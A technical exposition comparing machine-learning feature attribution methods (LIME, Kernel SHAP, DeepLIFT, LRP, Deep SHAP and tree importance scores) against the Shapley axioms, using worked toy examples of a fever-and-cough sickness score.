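One possible repair to LIME is to add the two constraints and leave its other weights unchanged. Suppose a model outputs 1 if fever and cough are both present and 0 otherwise, and headache has no effect.

| Weights | Fever | Cough | Headache | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halved for each removed symptom | ⅔ | ⅔ | 0 | 4/3 |
| Halved, with the two constraints | 5/9 | 5/9 | −1/9 | 1 |
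| Shapley kernel | ½ | ½ | 0 | 1 |

The constraints correct the total, but the headache now gets a negative attribution although it contributes nothing. It also contributes nothing to a model that always outputs 0, where it would get 0, so consistency fails. Young's theorem implies that this failure is unavoidable. Product weights show that many rules besides the Shapley value satisfy consistency and symmetry, but only the Shapley value also satisfies local accuracy with the correct base value.

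### Credit and proof

The regression result is older than SHAP. Pei credits it to Charnes, Golany, Keane and Rousseau, who in 1988 solved the constrained problem for any weights that depend only on a coalition's size. They called the solutions generalized Shapley values, and the second row of the table is an example. Weights proportional to 1/(M − 2 choose |z'| − 1) give the ordinary Shapley value, so multiplying Lundberg and Lee's kernel by a constant doesn't change the solution. Lundberg and Lee say in a footnote that they noticed the parallel with this econometrics work while preparing their paper.

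Van Batenburg found a gap in Lundberg and Lee's proof. They gave the empty and full coalitions a finite weight c, solved the regression and let c grow without limit. This gives the limit of the solutions, but they assumed without proof that the limit also solves the problem with infinite weights. The assumption is correct for the sickness score. With c = 100, the attributions are 1 and 1 and the constant is about 0.02. The constant approaches 0 as c grows.

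Van Batenburg suggests that Berge's maximum theorem might close the gap, but proves the Shapley kernel theorem without taking a limit. The proof imposes the two constraints from the start, eliminates the constant and one attribution, and solves for the others with matrix algebra. Van Batenburg then checks that each coalition's output has the same coefficient as in the Shapley formula. The theorem therefore holds despite the gap, and Van Batenburg's version also covers inputs with absent features.

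### Is it still LIME?

Lundberg and Lee introduced their method under the heading "Linear LIME + Shapley values". It keeps LIME's on-off features, queries to the model and linear regression. It uses a squared error without a penalty, which fits LIME's general formula because the formula leaves the error measure and penalty open.

The kernel is harder to reconcile with LIME. Ribeiro and colleagues define LIME's kernel as a measure of proximity to the input, whereas Pei notes that the Shapley kernel is high both very near the input and very far from it. With ten features, a coalition that lacks either one or nine of them has a weight of 0.1, while one that lacks five has a weight of only 0.0014. The empty coalition, which is furthest from the input, has infinite weight.

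Dropping the complexity penalty also removes LIME's means of keeping explanations short. Ribeiro and colleagues argued that nobody can understand a prediction when hundreds of features contribute to it, even if each feature's weight is visible.

Default tabular LIME is not very local either, but its users can narrow its kernel, whereas the Shapley kernel has no adjustable width. The Shapley kernel is best understood as a way to calculate Shapley values with LIME's weighted linear regression. The theorem does not justify treating LIME's own coefficients as approximations to those values. The two methods can also be useful for different questions. For the patient with both symptoms, a sufficiently narrow LIME kernel gives the fever a coefficient close to −3, which is its effect given the cough. The fever's Shapley value of 1 does not measure that effect.

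## DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation

LIME and Kernel SHAP need only a model's outputs, while DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) also use its weights and work only on neural networks. A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the results and a constant called the bias, and usually passes the sum through a nonlinear function. This is often the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which returns the sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Both methods first record the value of every neuron, then work backwards from the output, dividing each neuron's credit among the neurons that feed it.

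### How DeepLIFT works

Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, designed DeepLIFT partly for cases where gradients are uninformative. Suppose a network gives a patient a score of 5 for a fever, a cough or both, using the formula 5 − 5 · ReLU(1 − F − C), where F is 1 for a fever, C is 1 for a cough, and each is 0 otherwise. For a patient with both symptoms, the ReLU outputs 0 and a small change in either input has no effect, so both gradients are zero. DeepLIFT compares the patient with a reference input, such as a patient with neither symptom, and divides the difference of 5 between their scores equally between fever and cough.

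In DeepLIFT, the user chooses a reference input r, and running the network on r gives every neuron a reference activation. A neuron's Δ is its activation on the input being explained minus its reference activation. DeepLIFT requires the contributions to a neuron to add up to that neuron's Δ, a property called summation-to-delta. For the whole network, this is local accuracy with φ_0 = f(r).

The calculation uses multipliers. An input's multiplier is its contribution to a neuron divided by the input's own Δ, so it resembles a gradient taken over a large step. The basic version of DeepLIFT has two rules:

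- Linear rule: in a weighted sum, each input's multiplier is its weight. The bias cancels because it is the same for both inputs to the network.
- Rescale rule: for a function with one input, such as a ReLU, the multiplier is the change in the output divided by the change in the input.

DeepLIFT multiplies these numbers along each path from a feature to the output and adds up the products, as the chain rule does for gradients. A single backward pass therefore gives the contributions of all features.

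### Two networks with the same scores

Two different networks can produce the original sickness score:

A = 5(F + C) − 8 · ReLU(F + C − 1)

B = 5(F + C) − 8 · ReLU(3F + C − 3)

Both output 0 for a healthy patient, 5 for either symptom alone and 2 for the two together. The table shows explanations of the score of 2, with a healthy patient as the reference.

| Step | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
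| Input to the ReLU, healthy patient | −1 | −3 |
| Input to the ReLU, both symptoms | 1 | 1 |
| Change in the ReLU's output | 1 | 1 |
| Rescale multiplier | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Fever's attribution | 5 − 8 · ½ · 1 = 1 | 5 − 8 · ¼ · 3 = −1 |
| Cough's attribution | 5 − 8 · ½ · 1 = 1 | 5 − 8 · ¼ · 1 = 3 |

Both pairs of attributions add up to 2, so local accuracy holds. But the two networks have the same output for every coalition, so each symptom's marginal contributions are also the same. Consistency therefore requires each symptom to get the same attribution in both networks, but the attributions differ. Symmetry also fails in network B, because the two symptoms make the same marginal contributions but get −1 and 3.

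The Rescale rule divides the interaction of −8 in proportion to the weights inside the ReLU. In A the weights are 1 and 1, so each symptom gets −4. In B they are 3 and 1, so the fever gets −6 and the cough gets −2. The Shapley value always divides the interaction equally.

Lundberg and Lee used their uniqueness theorem to infer that DeepLIFT violates consistency, since it satisfies local accuracy and missingness but does not give Shapley values. That inference is invalid without symmetry among the premises, but the two networks show that DeepLIFT does violate consistency.

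### Implementation invariance

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, raised a related objection. They call two networks functionally equivalent if they have the same output for every possible input, and they require an attribution method to treat such networks alike. They call this requirement implementation invariance. Their counterexample uses the networks

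f = ReLU(ReLU(x_1) − 1 − ReLU(x_2))

g = ReLU(ReLU(x_1 − 1) − ReLU(x_2))

The expressions inside the outer ReLU differ only when x_1 is below 1, and then both networks output 0. At the input (3, 1), both output 1.

| Method, with reference (0, 0) | Network f | Network g |
|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT, Rescale rule | 1.5, −0.5 | 2, −1 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.5, −0.5 | 1.5, −0.5 |
| Shapley value | 1.5, −0.5 | 1.5, −0.5 |

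In f, the input to the outer ReLU rises by 2 but its output rises by only 1, so the Rescale rule halves the contributions of x_1 and x_2 from 3 and −1 to 1.5 and −0.5. In g, the inner ReLU first reduces the contribution of x_1 from 3 to 2, and the outer ReLU then leaves the contributions at 2 and −1.

Sundararajan and colleagues attribute the failure to the fact that the chain rule does not generally hold for finite steps. The inequality they use to show this is an equality, because its middle terms cancel. The problem instead arises when a neuron has several inputs, because the ratio of two changes then does not determine how to divide the effect among them.

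A network often has more parameters than it needs, so two training runs can arrive at different weights for the same function. The practical concern is that the explanation would then depend on which weights the training happened to find.

Consistency implies implementation invariance, because equivalent networks define the same game. The converse is false, as networks A and B show. If F and C can be fractions, perhaps measuring severity, the two networks are not equivalent, because a moderate fever of ½ with a full cough scores 3.5 in A and 7.5 in B. Implementation invariance then allows the different attributions that consistency still forbids. Integrated Gradients satisfies implementation invariance but gives (1, 1) for A and (−1, 3) for B, as DeepLIFT does.

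If symptoms can only be 0 or 1, A and B compute the same function. Both methods' attributions then depend on how the networks would behave for inputs that no patient can have.

### The rules of relevance propagation

*On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced LRP to show how much each pixel contributes to an image classifier's prediction. LRP starts by giving the output neuron a relevance equal to the prediction. *What is relevant in a text document?* describes the total relevance as staying the same in every layer.

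In the basic rule, a neuron j with relevance R_j passes to its input i the share

(a_i · w_ij / z_j) · R_j

Here a_i is the value of the input, w_ij is its weight, and z_j is the neuron's sum before the nonlinear function. In *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) include the bias in z_j, so part of the relevance goes to the bias instead of the inputs.

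In network A, the fever contributes 5 to the output, the cough 5 and the hidden ReLU −8, for a total of 2. The hidden sum is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, so the ReLU's relevance of −8 splits into −8 for each symptom and 8 for the bias. Adding each symptom's direct 5 gives it a total of −3. In network B, the hidden sum is 3 + 1 − 3 = 1, so the fever receives −24, the cough −8 and the bias 24. Adding the direct 5 again gives totals of −19 for the fever and −3 for the cough.

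The attributions sum to −6 in A and −22 in B, but f(x) − f(0) is 2 in both. Local accuracy therefore fails unless one counts the relevance that goes to the biases instead of the features, and consistency fails as well.

The main variants change the denominator or treat positive and negative contributions differently.

| LRP rule | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Basic rule, bias included | −3, −3 | −19, −3 |
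| Basic rule, bias left out | 1, 1 | −1, 3 |
| Positive contributions only | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The ε-rule adds a small number ε, with the sign of z_j, to the denominator to avoid division by a number close to zero. In practice ε is not always small, and *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* used ε = 1 in the last layer of its networks. Using that value throughout network A, with the bias included, would change each symptom's score from −3 to ⅔. The effect would be smaller in a network whose sums are much larger than 1.

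The αβ-rule divides relevance separately among the positive and negative contributions to a neuron. The positive group gets α times the neuron's relevance and the negative group −β times, where α − β = 1. The last row of the table uses α = 1 and β = 0, which sends nothing to the hidden ReLU because its contribution is negative. The prediction of 2 is then split between the two symptoms in proportion to their direct contributions, which are both 5.

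This matches the Shapley values only by coincidence. If cough alone scores 3 instead of 5, the network can be written as 5F + 3C − 6 · ReLU(F + C − 1). The same rule gives 1.25 and 0.75, whereas the Shapley values are 2 and 0.

Users often combine several of these rules in one network. The histopathology paper, for example, used the αβ-rule in the convolutional layers of its network. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) treats the choice of rule for each layer as a design decision that needs justification.

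### Is LRP a special case of DeepLIFT?

Lundberg and Lee described LRP as equivalent to DeepLIFT "with the reference activations of all neurons fixed to zero", and credited the observation to Shrikumar and colleagues. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) had been more careful in *Not Just a Black Box*, writing that the two methods give similar results if all reference activations are zero, as happens when all biases and reference inputs are zero. They added that biases are often not zero in practice.

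Ancona and colleagues proved that the ε-rule, with a negligible ε, matches DeepLIFT's Rescale rule with a zero reference input if the network has no biases and every nonlinear function returns 0 for an input of 0. ReLU and tanh satisfy the second condition, but the sigmoid does not, because it returns ½ for an input of 0. Networks A and B have biases, so the result does not apply to them. For A, the basic rule gives attributions of −3 and −3, while DeepLIFT gives 1 and 1.

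Leaving the bias out of the denominator makes the two methods agree on A and B, because the hidden ReLU happens to output 0 for a healthy patient. They disagree if everybody's score starts at 10, so that a patient with both symptoms scores 12. The game is unchanged and DeepLIFT still gives each symptom 1, but this version of LRP divides the full 12 between the symptoms, giving each 6. The output neuron's reference activation is now 10, and DeepLIFT users cannot just set it to zero, because the method computes reference activations by running the network on the reference input.

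In 2016, Shrikumar and colleagues showed that the basic LRP rule with biases included reduces to gradient × input, which multiplies each feature's gradient by its value. Ancona and colleagues prove this for networks whose only nonlinear functions are ReLUs. In network A, the gradient for each symptom is 5 − 8 = −3, which is also its LRP score. Sarpong and Commey state the equivalence for ReLU networks without biases, where how the rule treats biases makes no difference.

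This equivalence also limits the objection that LRP violates implementation invariance. Sundararajan and colleagues report that LRP gives different attributions for their networks f and g. Without biases in the denominators, LRP gives (1.5, −0.5) for f and (2, −1) for g, as DeepLIFT does. With biases included, it gives (3, −1) for both, because gradients depend only on the function a network computes. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) repeats that LRP and DeepLIFT violate the axiom, but only some LRP rules do.

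Gradient × input scores can jump even when the output barely changes. For a ReLU with one input x and a bias of −10, the score of x jumps from 0 to just over 10 as x passes 10, whereas DeepLIFT's contribution rises continuously from 0.

Ancona and colleagues found that LRP's ε-rule failed to produce meaningful attributions for networks with sigmoid or softplus functions. They suggest that this happens because the ratio of a function's output to its input can become very large. For example, a sigmoid with an input of 0.01 outputs about 0.5, so the ratio is about 50.

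### Separating positive and negative contributions

Removing the biases makes the methods agree, but their shared answer can still be a poor one. The following network gives all four sickness scores without biases:

−3F + 5C + 8 · ReLU(F − C)

For a patient with both symptoms, F − C is 0, as it is for a healthy patient. The ReLU outputs 0 in both cases, so it contributes nothing. If we take the ReLU's slope at 0 to be 0, LRP and the Rescale rule both assign −3 to the fever and 5 to the cough. Yet the network's output equals 5F + 5C − 8 · min(F, C) for every F and C, so swapping the values of F and C never changes it.

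Shrikumar and colleagues found the same failure for the function min(i_1, i_2) with a zero reference, where the Rescale rule assigns everything to the smaller input. In 2017 they therefore added the RevealCancel rule, which splits the contributions to a neuron's sum into a positive and a negative group. It treats the two groups as players in a game and uses their Shapley values.

In the network without biases, the fever adds 1 to the ReLU's input and the cough subtracts 1. The fever raises the ReLU's output from 0 to 1 if it comes first and leaves it at 0 if it comes second, so its average effect is ½. By the same reasoning, the cough's is −½. RevealCancel therefore gives the fever −3 + 8 · ½ = 1 and the cough 5 − 8 · ½ = 1, which are the Shapley values. It does not help with network B, where the attributions remain −1 and 3 because both symptoms contribute positively to the hidden sum and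 so fall into the same group.

For min(x_1, x_2) at (1, 3), Sundararajan and colleagues compare Integrated Gradients, which gives everything to x_1, with the Shapley values, which are ½ each. They call a preference for either "somewhat subjective". One can defend giving everything to x_1 because only a change in x_1 would alter the output near this input. That defence does not apply to the sickness score for a patient with both symptoms, where F and C are equal and there is no reason to credit one more than the other.

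Shrikumar and colleagues also tested RevealCancel on handwritten digits. They used each method's attributions to choose up to 157 pixels, or 20% of the image, to erase in order to turn one digit into another. RevealCancel changed the classifier's scores more effectively than the other backward-pass methods they tested.

### Deep SHAP

Lundberg and Lee proposed Deep SHAP as a more systematic repair. It derives DeepLIFT's multipliers from Shapley values, in four steps:

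1. Compute exact Shapley values for each small component of the network, such as a weighted sum, a nonlinear function or a maximum.
2. Divide each Shapley value by the difference between that input and its reference value to get a multiplier.
3. Combine the multipliers with the chain rule.
4. Multiply each feature's combined multiplier by the feature's difference from its reference value.

This improves the treatment of components with several inputs. For the maximum of 3 and 2, with references of 0, DeepLIFT's 2016 rule gives 3 to the larger input and 0 to the smaller. The Shapley values are 2 and 1, because the smaller input raises the maximum by 2 if it is added first. For the product of two neurons, the 2016 rule already gives the Shapley values.

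For a function with one input, however, the Shapley value is the whole change in the output, so Deep SHAP's multiplier is the same as the Rescale rule's. Deep SHAP therefore also gives −1 and 3 for network B with a healthy patient as the reference, and does not restore consistency.

Combining the Shapley values of two components does not generally give the Shapley values of the whole. In network B, the sum 3F + C − 3 has exact Shapley values of 3 for the fever and 1 for the cough, and the single input to the ReLU has a value of 1. The chain rule combines these into ¾ for the fever and ¼ for the cough. But the complete neuron, ReLU(3F + C − 3), outputs 1 if both symptoms are present and 0 otherwise, so its Shapley values are ½ and ½. The backward pass never uses the neuron's output when only one symptom is present, which is 0 in both cases.

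Lundberg and Lee label the last step a "linear approximation". In *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values of Local Components* (2019), Chen, Lundberg and Lee write that passing nonlinear attributions back linearly is "clearly an approximation", but that it is fast and guarantees local accuracy. The result is exact for a fully linear network.

Chen and colleagues also corrected the 2017 version's use of the average input as the reference. If all four combinations of symptoms are equally common, the average score is 3, but A and B output 5 for the average input, (½, ½). Chen and colleagues proved that one should instead calculate SHAP values against each background example and average the results.

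| Background: all four combinations | Base value | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep SHAP, average input as the reference | 5 | −1.5, −1.5 | −3.5, 0.5 |
| Deep SHAP, averaged over references | 3 | −0.5, −0.5 | −1, 0 |
| Shapley value | 3 | −0.5, −0.5 | −0.5, −0.5 |

In the first row, the input to network B's ReLU rises from −1 to 1 and its output from 0 to 1, so the multiplier is ½. The fever gets ½ · (5 − 12) = −3.5 and the cough ½ · (5 − 4) = 0.5.

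Averaging over references also removes a bias in explanations of images. With a black image as the only reference, a black pixel never differs from its reference value, so it gets no credit. When Chen and colleagues explained a classifier of small photographs this way, dark regions received low attributions. With 1,000 random training images as references, dark regions could receive credit too.

### How accurate the approximation is

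*Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) classifies DeepLIFT and Deep SHAP as biased estimators of Shapley values. Sampling methods such as Kernel SHAP get closer to the exact values as they run the model more times. Using more background examples does not remove Deep SHAP's error on network B, because the error comes from the backward pass.

Other estimators reduce this bias. Deep Approximate Shapley Propagation (DASP), which replaces the values of neurons with probability distributions, had a lower bias than DeepLIFT in an empirical study, but it needs many more model evaluations than Deep SHAP. Shallow ShapNets give exact values, but only for networks with a special architecture.

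Changing how the RevealCancel rule groups contributions can also bring it closer to the Shapley values. In network B, the symptoms contribute 3 and 1 to the hidden sum. Splitting them at their mean of 2, instead of at 0, puts them in separate groups and gives the correct attributions of 1 and 1. Chen and colleagues tested a variant called RevealCancel^Mean on the function ReLU(x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4 + 100), for which they could compute exact Shapley values. Its errors were much smaller than the Rescale rule's and somewhat smaller than the original RevealCancel rule's.

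Most practical tests do not measure how far attributions are from the exact Shapley values. In one experiment, Chen and colleagues explained a neural network that fed its output into a tree model, then revealed features to the model in order of importance. Deep SHAP's ranking did slightly better than those of two sampling methods, a difference they attribute partly to sampling noise. Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021), in *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, report equally salient explanations an order of magnitude faster than methods that treat the model as a black box. These results support Deep SHAP as a practical tool, but attributions can rank features usefully and still be inaccurate.

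*Low resource entanglement classification from neural network interpretability* (2026) describes the SHAP software's version, DeepExplainer, as accurate in many practical settings, but adds that its values are approximate for nonlinear models and depend on the background sample.

Exact Shapley values are becoming available for larger networks. In *Verified SHAP*, Boetius, Bassan and colleagues (2026) compute upper and lower bounds on each value and tighten them until they meet. They tested a digit classifier with the image divided into 64 blocks, which gives more than 10^19 coalitions. They obtained exact values in 34 seconds because the value function was constant across many coalitions. On tabular data they obtained exact values for up to 25 features, but for three datasets with fewer than 60 features they could not obtain even tight bounds. They warn that existing estimators, including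 Deep SHAP, can be inaccurate when features interact strongly. Their method could be used to measure Deep SHAP's errors on such networks.

### Reasons to use the network's internals

The strongest practical argument for DeepLIFT and LRP is speed. An image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features, and Sundararajan and colleagues point out that evaluating a single ordering of the features takes 10,000 runs of the network. DeepLIFT and LRP score all the pixels in one backward pass.

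Another argument is that a user may want to understand the internal computation. Networks A and B reach the same scores in different ways, and an engineer might want to know that B's hidden neuron gives fever three times the weight of cough. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* recommends LRP for this kind of audit, to check which variables a network relies on and whether this fits physical expectations. Neither method's designers set out to make attributions depend only on coalition values, so violating consistency is a defect only if one wants such attributions.

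Shrikumar and colleagues also give a reason to prefer the Rescale rule over RevealCancel, their Shapley-based rule, in some layers. If a neuron's input stays below the threshold at which it responds, the input may be noise, and the Rescale rule gives it no credit. RevealCancel may still give credit to the input's positive and negative parts separately. In a test on simulated DNA sequences, using Rescale in the convolutional layers and RevealCancel in the fully connected layer produced less noise than using RevealCancel throughout.

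However, an explanation computed by a backward pass may not reflect the whole network. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf) tested many backward-pass methods, including LRP, and found that the explanations from all except DeepLIFT did not depend on the parameters of later layers. This cannot be true of every LRP rule, since the basic rule with biases equals gradient × input in ReLU networks and so depends on later weights. Still, the finding is a serious problem for anyone who uses an affected rule to audit a network.

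*On the interpretability of neural network decoders* (2025) reverses Lundberg and Lee's classification by treating the Deep SHAP approximation as one propagation rule within a broad LRP family. For the decoders studied, the other LRP rules gave less detailed attributions and less clear interpretations. This favours the Shapley-based rule for that application, but its values are still approximate.

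*Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks* (2026) gives LRP a foundation that does not involve a game. It uses the activations of the active neurons to define a reference pattern for how relevance should flow backwards through them. It then selects the relevance-conserving flow that is closest to this pattern in relative entropy. Choosing an LRP rule therefore means choosing a reference pattern. Because the flow depends on a particular network's connections and activations, this foundation does not require networks A and B to receive the same attributions.

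## Evidence and arguments for requiring consistency

DeepLIFT violates consistency because its scores depend on how a network computes its output. Common importance scores for tree-based models have a similar problem, and Lundberg and Lee draw their main practical argument for requiring consistency from these models.

### Two small trees

A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions, called splits, and ends at a leaf that holds the output. Tree-based models usually combine many such trees. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* criticizes three ways of scoring their features:

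- Split count: the number of splits that use the feature.
- Gain: the total reduction in the model's error from splits on the feature.
- Saabas: the change in the average output at each split on the path that a particular input takes, credited to the feature used there.

The first two describe a whole model, while the Saabas method explains a single prediction.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *Consistent feature attribution for tree ensembles*, introduced a pair of trees on which all three go wrong. In the 2018 version, tree A outputs 80 for a patient with both fever and cough, and 0 for everyone else. Tree B is the same except that a cough adds 10 points, so it outputs 10 for cough alone and 90 for both. All four combinations of symptoms are equally common, so the average output is 20 for tree A and 25 for tree B. Tree A splits on fever first, but tree B splits on cough first because cough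 now reduces the error more.

For a patient with both symptoms, the Saabas method starts at tree A's average of 20. The average among patients with a fever is 40, so the fever gets a credit of 20. The cough then raises the output from 40 to 80, so it gets 40. In tree B, the cough comes first and raises the average from 25 to 50, so it gets 25. The fever then raises the output from 50 to 90. The cough gets less credit in tree B than in tree A, although tree B depends on it more.

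The same calculation for the other scores gives these results. Gain here is the reduction in mean squared error, and the last row shows how much shuffling a feature's values among the patients raises that error.

| Score | Tree A: fever, cough | Tree B: fever, cough |
|---|---|---|
| Saabas, both symptoms present | 20, 40 | 40, 25 |
| SHAP, both symptoms present | 30, 30 | 30, 35 |
| Split count | 1, 2 | 2, 1 |
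| Gain | 400, 800 | 800, 625 |
| Average size of SHAP values | 20, 20 | 20, 25 |
| Shuffling | 1,600, 1,600 | 1,600, 2,050 |

In tree A, the cough's marginal contribution to the prediction is 20 when it comes first and 40 when it comes second. In tree B, these contributions rise to 25 and 45, so a consistent method cannot lower the cough's attribution. The fever contributes 20 and 40 in both trees, so its attribution should not change, but its Saabas value doubles.

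Gain fails in the same way. In tree A, splitting on cough reduces the squared error by 400 if it is the first split and by 800 if it is the second. In tree B, the reductions are larger, at 625 and 1,025 respectively. Cough's gain still falls from 800 to 625, because cough is the second split in tree A and the first in tree B.

The documentation of the SHAP software has a similar pair of trees. The first outputs 1 when two features are both present and 0 otherwise, and each feature has a SHAP value of 0.375. The second adds 1 to that output whenever the first feature is present, which raises that feature's value to 0.875 and leaves the other's at 0.375.

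### Depth in the tree

The Saabas method gives more credit to splits further down the tree. Suppose a tree outputs 1 only if ten features are all present, and each is present half the time, independently of the others. The average output starts at 1/1,024 and doubles at each split on the path to 1, so the feature at the root gets about 0.001 and the feature at the last split gets 0.5. All ten features play the same role in the model, and SHAP gives each about 0.1. Training algorithms usually put the most useful split at the root, so the Saabas method tends to give too little credit to the most important features.

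The Saabas method is inconsistent because it takes its order from the tree, and the order can change when the model does. *Explainable AI for Trees* attributes the inconsistency to the failure to average over all orders, but that is not quite the cause, since a rule that always uses the same order is consistent. The cough would get 40 in tree A and 45 in tree B if fever always came first, and 20 and 25 if cough always came first.

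The order of the splits in tree A is also arbitrary, because splitting on either symptom at the root would reduce the error by 400. A tree that split on cough first would make the same predictions, but the Saabas values would be 40 for fever and 20 for cough. As with DeepLIFT, two models that compute the same function can get different explanations.

*Explainable AI for Trees* shows that the problem would disappear with an infinite number of fully grown random trees on binary features. Saabas values then converge to SHAP values because every order occurs equally often. Real ensembles, however, are finite, and their training algorithms choose the splits deliberately.

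### Do consistent scores work better?

Lundberg and Lee compared SHAP and Saabas values using data from 518 participants in an Alzheimer's study. They trained 300 trees to predict a cognitive score from 200 measures of gene expression, then grouped participants whose predictions had similar attributions. Groups based on SHAP values explained significantly more of the variation in the cognitive score than groups based on Saabas values. Groups based on the original gene measures did no better than chance.

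This comparison is useful because both sets of attributions satisfy local accuracy, so the difference comes from how each method divides the prediction. However, it covers only one dataset and one use. SHAP values made better inputs for this clustering, but that might not be true of every consistent rule.

*Explainable AI for Trees* also reports a benchmark of eight explanation methods on 21 measures. The exact tree version of SHAP performed best overall on a kidney disease dataset and two synthetic ones. But the measures include local accuracy and consistency, so SHAP scores well partly because it satisfies its own axioms.

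### What people consider fair

Lundberg and Lee tested their theorem against human judgment in two studies on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They assumed that a good explanation of a model should agree with one from a person who understands the model. In the first study, 30 people divided a sickness score of 2 between fever and cough. In the second, 52 people read a story about three men who earned money according to the highest score among them. The men answered 5, 4 and 0 questions correctly, so they earned $5, which the participants divided among the three.

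The Shapley split of the $5 gives $3 to the first man, $2 to the second and $0 to the third. Either of the first two could have earned $4, so they share that amount equally. Only the first could have earned the remaining dollar, so he gets all of it. The third man adds nothing to any group.

In *Explainable Machine Learning for Science and Medicine*, Lundberg (2019) reports two tasks in which people's answers were compared with those of explanation methods. The sickness score task used SHAP and LIME, and the profit task also used the original version of DeepLIFT. The most common human answers agreed much more closely with SHAP than with the other methods.

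DeepLIFT's original rule for a maximum gives the whole $5 to the first man. LIME's answer depends on its settings. If it halves a coalition's weight for each feature removed and has no penalty, it gives each symptom −⅓ and the three men $2.33, $1.33 and nothing. If it weights all coalitions equally, it gives each symptom 1 and the men $3, $2 and nothing, as SHAP does.

The studies cannot show that people prefer Shapley values to every alternative, because the Banzhaf value, which weights all coalitions equally, agrees with the Shapley value on both tasks. The Banzhaf value can violate local accuracy on other tasks. The sickness score task distinguishes between even fewer methods, because any method that divides the total equally gives 1 and 1.

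In a third study, reported in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, 34 people not selected for knowledge of machine learning saw tree A and learned that a patient's risk had risen from 20 to 80. They divided the 60-point increase between fever and cough, using any numbers they liked. The results favoured SHAP's equal split of 30 and 30 over the Saabas values of 20 and 40. *Explainable AI for Trees* later extended the approach to 12 scenarios with simple models. Methods based on Shapley values matched the human consensus in all 12, while the Saabas method did not.

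This is good evidence that people dislike unequal credit for features with equal roles. It is weaker evidence for consistency, which concerns a change from one model to another. A direct test would be to show people trees A and B together and ask them to divide the credit in each.

The studies used toy problems, so they do not establish that SHAP is faithful to a network with thousands of inputs. People can judge a model with two symptoms because they can see all of its outputs, but nobody can do this for such a large network. The profit story may also measure people's ideas about fair pay, which may differ from their ideas about how a model works.

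### Erasing parts of digits

Lundberg and Lee also extended Shrikumar and colleagues' digit-erasing test to SHAP and LIME. They tried to turn an 8 into a 3 and measured the change in log odds between the two digits over 20 random images. Methods closer to Shapley values did better, including a newer version of DeepLIFT that Shrikumar and colleagues had adapted to match those values more closely.

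Twenty images are a small sample, and the methods did not all explain the same quantity. SHAP and LIME explained the network's final output, while both versions of DeepLIFT explained a normalized version of the layer before it. Lundberg and Lee also modified LIME to work on single pixels, which improved its performance. The test measures how well an attribution selects pixels to erase together. A method could do well on it and still be inconsistent, because the test never changes the model.

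### When there is only one model to explain

One objection to requiring consistency is that it compares two models, while most users have only one. A doctor who wants to know why a patient got a high score may not care what another model would have done.

*Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* replies that without consistency, attributions cannot be used to compare features even within one model, since a feature with a large attribution might be less important than one with a small attribution. In Tree B, for example, the cough contributes more than the fever both when each is considered first (25 against 20) and when each is considered second (45 against 40), but its Saabas value is 25, compared with 40 for the fever.

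Consistency can rule this out if swapping two features' names also swaps their attributions. Swapping the names of fever and cough in tree B gives fever the larger contributions, so consistency requires fever's attribution to be at least as large as before. This new attribution is cough's original one, so cough's original attribution must have been at least as large as fever's.

Without the assumption about names, the argument fails, as the fixed-order rule shows. Consistency therefore makes features comparable only in combination with symmetry.

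A related objection is that consistency rarely applies to real changes in a model. With 20 features, each feature has 524,288 marginal contributions, one for each coalition of the others. Retraining will usually raise some and lower others, and consistency then allows the feature's attribution to move in either direction. But some simple changes meet the condition. The 10 points that tree B adds for a cough raise both of the cough's contributions by 5. A developer who made this change and then checked the gain scores would wrongly conclude that the model had become less dependent on cough.

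### Weaker forms of consistency

Consistency also prevents a feature's attribution from changing when only the other features' contributions change. In the earlier model with outputs 5, 9 and 6, the fever keeps its Shapley value of 1 although the prediction is 6 instead of 2, so its share of the prediction falls from a half to a sixth.

One can relax the requirement by also taking the total into account. Under weak monotonicity, a player's value must not fall if the player's marginal contributions and v(N) all rise or stay the same. This allows blends of the Shapley value and equal division, which game theorists call egalitarian Shapley values:

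φ_i = α · Sh_i + (1 − α) · v(N)/M

Here Sh_i is the Shapley value, M is the number of players, and α is a number from 0 to 1. Casajus and Huettner proved in 2014 that, with three or more players, these are the only efficient and symmetric rules that satisfy weak monotonicity.

With α = ½, the fever gets 1 in the sickness score and 2 in the model with the larger total, so it gets part of an increase that came entirely from the cough. Among people, this could be a reasonable form of solidarity. It is harder to defend for features, because eye colour would also get a share. If a patient's eye colour is recorded along with fever and cough, the same rule gives 5/6 of a point each to fever and cough and 1/3 to eye colour.

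In *A Polynomial-Time Axiomatic Alternative to SHAP for Feature Attribution*, Hiraki, Ishihara and colleagues (2026) accept that a group might give a little to a member who contributes nothing, but they consider it undesirable to credit a feature that has no effect on the prediction.

Someone who rejects full consistency as too strong can still arrive at the same attributions by combining the null-player axiom with efficiency, symmetry and weak monotonicity. A blend with weight α on the Shapley value and 1 − α on equal division gives a null player (1 − α) · v(N)/M, which is zero in every game only if α = 1. The four axioms therefore single out the Shapley value when there are three or more features.

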